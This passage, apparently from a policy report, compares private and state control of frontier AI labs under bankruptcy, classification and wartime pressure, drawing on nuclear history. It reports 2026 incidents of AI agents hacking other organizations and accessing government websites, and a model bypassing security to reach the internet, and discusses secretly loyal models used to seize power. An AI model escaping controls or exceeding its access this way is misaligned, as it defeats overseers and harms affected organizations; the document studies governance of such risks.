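But the Treasury wouldn't have to accept those terms. A lab that needed cash within weeks could hardly refuse if the government demanded board seats or the end of the founders' special share. The first federal loan to General Motors, in December 2008, even required the company to try to get rid of its private planes. The trustees and founders would have to consent to a change in their rights, but they might prefer that to bankruptcy.

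Bankruptcy would remove their veto. After a rescue like GM's, the trust could still elect directors of the old company, but that company would have little left except debts. The OpenAI Foundation would be in the same position. According to KSL, Anthropic's charter would require the old company's directors to follow its public-benefit provisions even if someone else obtained the trust's share. However, the charter wouldn't bind a buyer of the company's assets.

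If Anthropic instead reorganized under Chapter 11 and kept its assets, its share structure would still be at risk. Bankruptcy law requires a reorganized company's charter to ban non-voting shares and distribute votes appropriately among the classes that have them. Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes, and the founders' share has a majority of the votes but no claim on profits. Creditors who had accepted shares in place of the billions of dollars they were owed would have strong grounds to object to both arrangements.

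The Treasury might want to keep something like the trust. In 2009 the government put its controlling shares in AIG into a trust with three independent trustees, partly to keep political appointees out of the company's decisions. A similar trust for a rescued lab could reduce the conflict of interest that comes with government ownership. But unless its terms mentioned safety, the trustees would mainly have to protect the taxpayers' investment.

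### What classification does to published reports

The government can't classify a private company's report at will. Under the executive order that has governed most classification since 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since a separate law restricts it no matter who writes it. A rated order for chips or for an ordinary copy of Claude therefore wouldn't let the government classify Anthropic's risk report. The government could classify test results from a special military version, and after a seizure it would control nearly everything.

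Anthropic's policy already lets the company redact its public reports to comply with national security restrictions, and the company promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Its staff and outside reviewers are supposed to scrutinize what the public can't see. At least 200 employees receive the full reports, and reviewers receive everything except what the law forbids Anthropic to share.

Classification would disable both checks. Employees and reviewers would need an official reason to see the material and a security clearance, which can take months to get. The government could choose who got one. It might also forbid Anthropic to mention that anything had been redacted, if the military model's existence was itself secret.

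The most informative parts of published safety reports would probably disappear first. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and describes how the company monitors their use. An enemy could use some of those details to find a weakness. Outsiders have trouble checking such work even in peacetime. METR noted that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

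SB 53 would preserve a little more. It lets a company redact information for national security, but the company must say what kind of information it removed, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A later investigator could compare what the company knew with what it published.

### A lab left to itself

A lab could drop its safety commitments without any government involvement. If it ran short of money, its managers would look for savings and new revenue, and the most expensive commitments would be most at risk.

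A lab has no good financial reason to abandon its filters or risk reports, though it might lay off some of the staff who work on them. Anthropic has said that a newer version of its filters against weapons-related requests adds only about 1 percent to the computing cost of running a model. The company spent less than $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so dropping the filters would have saved less than $30 million. Risk reports cost little more than the time of the people who write them.

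A lab with five months of cash would use up more than half its remaining time if it delayed a new model by three months for testing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and it wrote that when it expected to have plenty of money. With half its revenue gone, Anthropic would find it much harder to maintain the pause on releases that it announced in November. Usage restrictions would come under the same financial pressure.

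If another company bought the lab, the buyer's policies would normally replace the lab's. If Google bought Anthropic, Claude would come under DeepMind's framework. Microsoft also has a safety framework, but neither it nor Amazon signed the White House accord. Safety policies can differ greatly between companies. Under xAI's risk framework of August 2025, a model could lie in nearly half of the cases on the company's chosen honesty test and still pass.

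While Anthropic is solvent, its founders can block a buyer whose policies they dislike. If a bankrupt company has promised customers not to sell their personal data, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman to examine a sale that would break the promise. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states went to court over the sale of customers' genetic data. The buyer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, agreed to honor 23andMe's privacy policy. Bankruptcy law has no such procedure for a safety framework, so objectors would have to persuade a judge that a buyer's plans for a model mattered to the sale.

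Bankruptcy doesn't exempt a lab from state safety law, but the law might not apply to the lab's buyer immediately. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and the law's main duties depend on the previous year's revenue. A new company that bought the weights and only ran them could argue that it had done no training and had no revenue the year before. California might answer that the company had taken over the old lab's business, but a court could take months to decide while the model was already in use.

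## Would AI development be safer in government hands?

A government takeover that ended a lab's safety framework could make the lab's models safer or more dangerous. Officials might write stricter rules, guard the weights better and stop labs from racing each other. They might also hurry, hide accidents and ignore critics. Almost no direct evidence exists, because no national government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. The best indirect evidence comes from the incentives of governments and companies, the history of state nuclear programs and the companies' behavior in 2026.

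### The case for state control

Protecting model weights from theft is probably the best reason for state control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from well-equipped foreign states without government help. The podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks China may already be stealing American weights, which would give it fuller access to those models than the US government has. A thief can remove a model's safeguards, so a lab's careful testing would offer little protection once the weights were stolen.

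However, the government could protect the labs without owning them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought, finds no reason in principle why Washington couldn't secure several private projects, or make them secure themselves. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but it also expects China to try harder and sooner to steal them. Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied the American one. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool built by the US National Security Agency, and within weeks someone had used it to spread the WannaCry virus to more than 200,000 computers.

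A state project could also end the commercial race at home. Competing labs have a reason to release models before they finish testing them, and each extra developer raises the chance that someone builds a dangerous model. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project might race each other and regulation could slow all the companies equally. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

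Another argument for a single project is that it could make pausing easier. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Even Barnett and Scher, who consider a national project far too dangerous, accept that it might make a later halt simpler because fewer developers would have to agree.

But a government can have the power to stop and not use it. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Forethought warns that a government that had justified its AI project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable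 lead.

Officials also have secret information about threats, such as which foreign agencies are attacking a lab and how far along a rival is. But they can share much of this with private companies whose staff have security clearances, as they do with defense contractors. Mistaken intelligence can also make a project less safe. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led the project to take more risks.

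### The case against

A classified project would lose much of the outside criticism that companies now get. It could hire inspectors with clearances, but they would work for the same government and couldn't take their worries to the press.

A military project might also have different aims. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for conflating two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that the United States should keep a decisive lead. Officials could pursue the lead and neglect safety governance. The armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable models, since a weapon they can't control is useless. But testing whether a finished model follows orders is easier than making sure nothing goes wrong while training a more capable one.

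It's unclear whether a national project would worsen the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a larger lead, which could allow it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But Forethought thinks that China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan, and that bureaucracy could reduce the American gain. In a war over Taiwan, the blockade would already have happened, so the U.S. government would risk less by provoking Beijing.

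Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both. They give a national project a low risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists, but a high risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. They give private development a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of the other two. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and both researchers favor an international halt. If they are right, nationalization would mostly exchange one set of risks for another without reducing the worst risk, loss of control.

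Forethought worries most about concentrated power. If one project had the only frontier models in the West, fewer people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose abuses. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. With fewer independent experts checking the models, somebody could more easily train one to be secretly loyal to a small group, which might then use it to seize power. A government could build checks and balances into the project, or let companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits.

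Private AI development also concentrates power. Four of Anthropic's founders can decide how to cast a majority of its ordinary votes. Citizens can vote out an elected government, provided it still holds elections after a catastrophe, but they can't vote out these founders. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives co-opted both OpenAI and Anthropic, although both were founded by people who feared unrestrained corporate AI.

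Forethought thinks centralization would probably do more harm than good, but it is very unsure. It would change its mind if only a single project could be kept secure, if regulation couldn't slow a domestic race, or if China turned out to be unable to speed up. It would also change its mind if misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its developers') were much more likely to cause a catastrophe than it estimates, which is below 10 percent. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than which one is chosen. It likes the idea of a state project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares models slightly behind its best with several companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project by several governments.

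Two other writers reject the choice. The R Street Institute's Adam Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation because he thinks government control of any kind would stifle innovation and competition. Slower innovation could be an advantage for someone worried about safety. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) says he believes neither companies nor states could control AI that exceeded people in autonomy, breadth and intelligence all at once. He wants legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through the chips themselves.

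### A design for a cautious state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. She assumes it already has and asks how the project could reduce its risks, drawing on interviews with experts. Her project has three priorities. It should keep checking how hard advanced AI is to control, stay willing to give up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven features:

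1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, a government system that cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
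2. **Pauses.** Any technical employee can stop a training run by telling one designated person, whom the project keeps away from the model in case it can manipulate people. Longer pauses need more senior approval. The president can also order an immediate halt. At several checkpoints, from the start of training to each new permission for the model, the team must present a safety case.
3. **An independent board.** Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid major steps. A supermajority must approve each checkpoint. The board judges only technical safety and leaves strategy to others.
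4. **Audits and risk estimates.** One team checks whether the project follows its rules and whether they work. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. **An intelligence and planning office.** Its staff track rival projects and work separately from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster. They also plan for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempted coup by insiders.
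6. **Research on verification.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries obey a treaty limiting AI, including controls built into chips.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The design assumes that AGI is likely to be extremely dangerous if a project builds it carelessly, and that the project's leaders would accept evidence of this. It also assumes that Congress would give up some control to the board, and that there are enough independent experts to fill it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more powerful than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI until researchers made a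 breakthrough.

A government at war would find this hard to accept. Letting any employee stop a training run would seem to invite sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse anticipates this and offers a weaker version, in which employees request a pause and auditors decide quickly. A wartime government would probably choose that version. It might also skip the board, since Congress would have to create it and the president would have to tolerate it.

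### Bostrom's case for private owners

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) wants AGI companies to stay in investors' hands, with many more foreign investors. In his example, a public AGI company sells shares worldwide, and any one foreign country can own up to perhaps 20 percent. Some shares carry far more votes than others, and the company might sell those high-vote shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government could still ban a product, vet staff to prevent spying, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes.

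Some of Bostrom's reasons concern safety directly. If a private company and a government were both involved, each could restrain the other. Foreign investors would have a stake in the American project's success, so they might be less eager to race against it or sabotage it. Corporate law is familiar and well tested, whereas a national project would need new institutions that might fail under pressure. Bostrom notes that even the vice president, Harry Truman, learned of the Manhattan Project only after President Roosevelt died.

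He also argues that private ownership would be fairer. A purely American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. If every American had an equal share, ownership would have a Gini coefficient of 0.96, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). He puts the figure for global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and even a large gap wouldn't show that the models were safer.

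Competition is the main difficulty in peacetime. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one AGI company or several, but he accepts that a leading company would find it harder to pause if competitors were close behind. He also expects AI development to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so he would consider putting government representatives inside the company.

A catastrophe would cause more trouble for Bostrom's plan. It relies on shareholders who want to protect valuable property, but a bankrupt lab's shares are worthless. In a war with China, Washington could freeze Chinese holdings. Bostrom also suggests that foreign governments might hold keys that could together shut down the company's data centers if the United States tried to seize the company. No president would accept that during a war. His model is therefore more useful for reducing the chance of conflict than for running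 a lab during one.

### What the nuclear record suggests

The US government has run dangerous technology both badly and well, sometimes in the same years.

| Program | Safety record | Pressure to hurry | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project workplaces, 1943–45 | 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, about 62% below the rate in private industry | Extreme | Almost none |
| Hanford plutonium plants, from 1944 | About 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine released, and about a million gallons of waste leaked | Extreme, then high | Very few until the 1980s |
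| Army reactor SL-1, Idaho, 1958–61 | Three operators killed | Moderate | Weak |
| Navy reactors, since 1953 | No known reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years | Moderate | Some expert review of designs |

The Manhattan Project protected its workers from ordinary industrial accidents fairly well because it already knew how to prevent them. It handled new dangers less well. When a dispute with construction workers delayed a site outside Chicago, the physicists built the first nuclear reactor under a university sports stadium instead. They started it in December 1942, in the middle of the city, and their boss hadn't told the university's president. After the war, two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core.

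Rushed production at Hanford increased contamination. The plants dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, which released radioactive iodine into the air. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so if the fuel is left for 90 days before it is dissolved, less than 0.05 percent remains. In 1945 the army wanted plutonium quickly, so Hanford kept the waits short. Hanford released 700,000 curies of the iodine, most of it that year, compared with about 15 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

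Hanford's managers knew about the danger, but people living nearby didn't. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive material by processing fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. The public learned of the release in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of old documents.

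The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, had a conflict of interest because a 1954 law required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1965 it chose not to publish a study that estimated a severe reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, up from 3,400 in its earlier estimate. It released the study in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit. By then, outside scientists had used public hearings to question the AEC's own experts, some of whom doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and moved civilian reactor regulation to a separate agency.

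The nuclear weapons plants had no such hearings, and the agencies that succeeded the AEC kept regulating them largely on their own. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made bomb parts, and its private operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Government-owned data centers run by contractors could have similar problems, because the government can fail to control a contractor even when it owns everything on the site.

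The navy's record is the best argument for a state project. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran its reactor program for more than 30 years, and his office controlled everything from design to training and disposal. It worked in secret, served a military purpose and both promoted and policed its own reactors, just as critics of a state AI project fear. (Two nuclear submarines did sink in the 1960s, though reactor accidents weren't the cause.)

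Several things made the navy different. Its crews lived beside the reactors, so mistakes threatened the people who made them. Rickover built prototypes on land, repeated similar designs and kept the same experts for years. An accident in a foreign port could have ended the program. The Soviet navy had similar technology but was in more of a hurry. When a cooling pipe failed on its submarine K-19 in 1961, the crew had no backup system and had to improvise one. Eight men died of radiation within three weeks.

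Secrecy and military control therefore don't necessarily cause accidents. They are most dangerous when an organization is rushing, doesn't fully understand its technology and can leave outsiders to bear the harm. A wartime state AI project would probably have all three problems. A model is also harder to contain than a reactor because it can be copied and sent elsewhere as a file.

### The companies' record in 2026

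Private labs can't claim to have AI under control. During tests in 2026, AI agents hacked other companies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed its agents had accessed the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission around mid-year, an intrusion the company hadn't noticed. In September, one of OpenAI's internal models bypassed security measures and reached the internet without permission.

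OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in response to the September incident, which it said set it back against competitors (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). The pause didn't keep it from releasing models for long. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by November 19, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

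On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was holding back new releases and postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Business Standard reports that Dario Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose to faster competitors.

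The companies have a better record of disclosure than the nuclear weapons plants. OpenAI's intrusion into government websites became public within months, whereas Hanford's 1949 experiment stayed secret for 36 years. This is partly because the agents reached other organizations' computers, and those organizations could complain. Outsiders can't count incidents that nobody has disclosed, and the White House accord doesn't help much because, as Görgen points out, it gives no public authority the right to receive reports.

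The pauses were also voluntary and fairly short, and OpenAI made its September pause only after losing control of a model. They show that private companies can stop, which some advocates of nationalization doubt, but not that they would stop for as long as safety required. Congress could make such restraint more reliable without nationalizing the companies. Wiblin thinks it could order them to secure their weights before training stronger models, and perhaps require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Supporters of such a law would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto.

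### How a catastrophe would change the comparison

Everything here is inference, since no frontier lab has been through a great-power war or an economic collapse.

A war would make a state project more reckless, because officials would fear losing, know little about what China was doing, and face few people able to object. A chip shortage would slow dangerous training for everyone, but a government that merged the labs and pooled their chips would undo part of that slowdown. The domestic race might also end without a merger. If OpenAI failed and nobody else could buy chips, Anthropic and Google would have fewer competitors, which would weaken one of the main reasons for nationalizing them.

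Financial trouble would make private labs more reckless too. Anthropic announced its six-week delay with nearly $250 billion in the bank. If OpenAI were losing $10 billion a month in a wartime slump, it would lose about $14 billion during a delay of the same length, or a third of its cash on the lower estimate, and its managers would find it very hard to wait.

The other catastrophes would change the balance differently. In a severe pandemic, a government would have less reason to race and more reason to guard models that could help someone make another pathogen, so the case for state protection of weights would be strongest. After a limited nuclear exchange, there might be little electricity for training. The main danger would then be existing models giving bad advice about fuel, food or medicine, and private owners would have no obvious advantage or disadvantage in preventing that. In a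 ruined economy, governments and companies would both struggle to keep enough experts to check their work.

In a conventional war, a solvent lab under binding rules, with government help to protect its model weights, would probably be safer than a state project racing China. A lab with only weeks of cash left might well be more dangerous than either. In that case, public money would improve safety if it came with an independent board that could stop the work, but Congress would have to create the board before the war. Congress did not create a safety board for the nuclear weapons plants until 1988, 44 years after Hanford's first reactor started, and that board can still only make recommendations.
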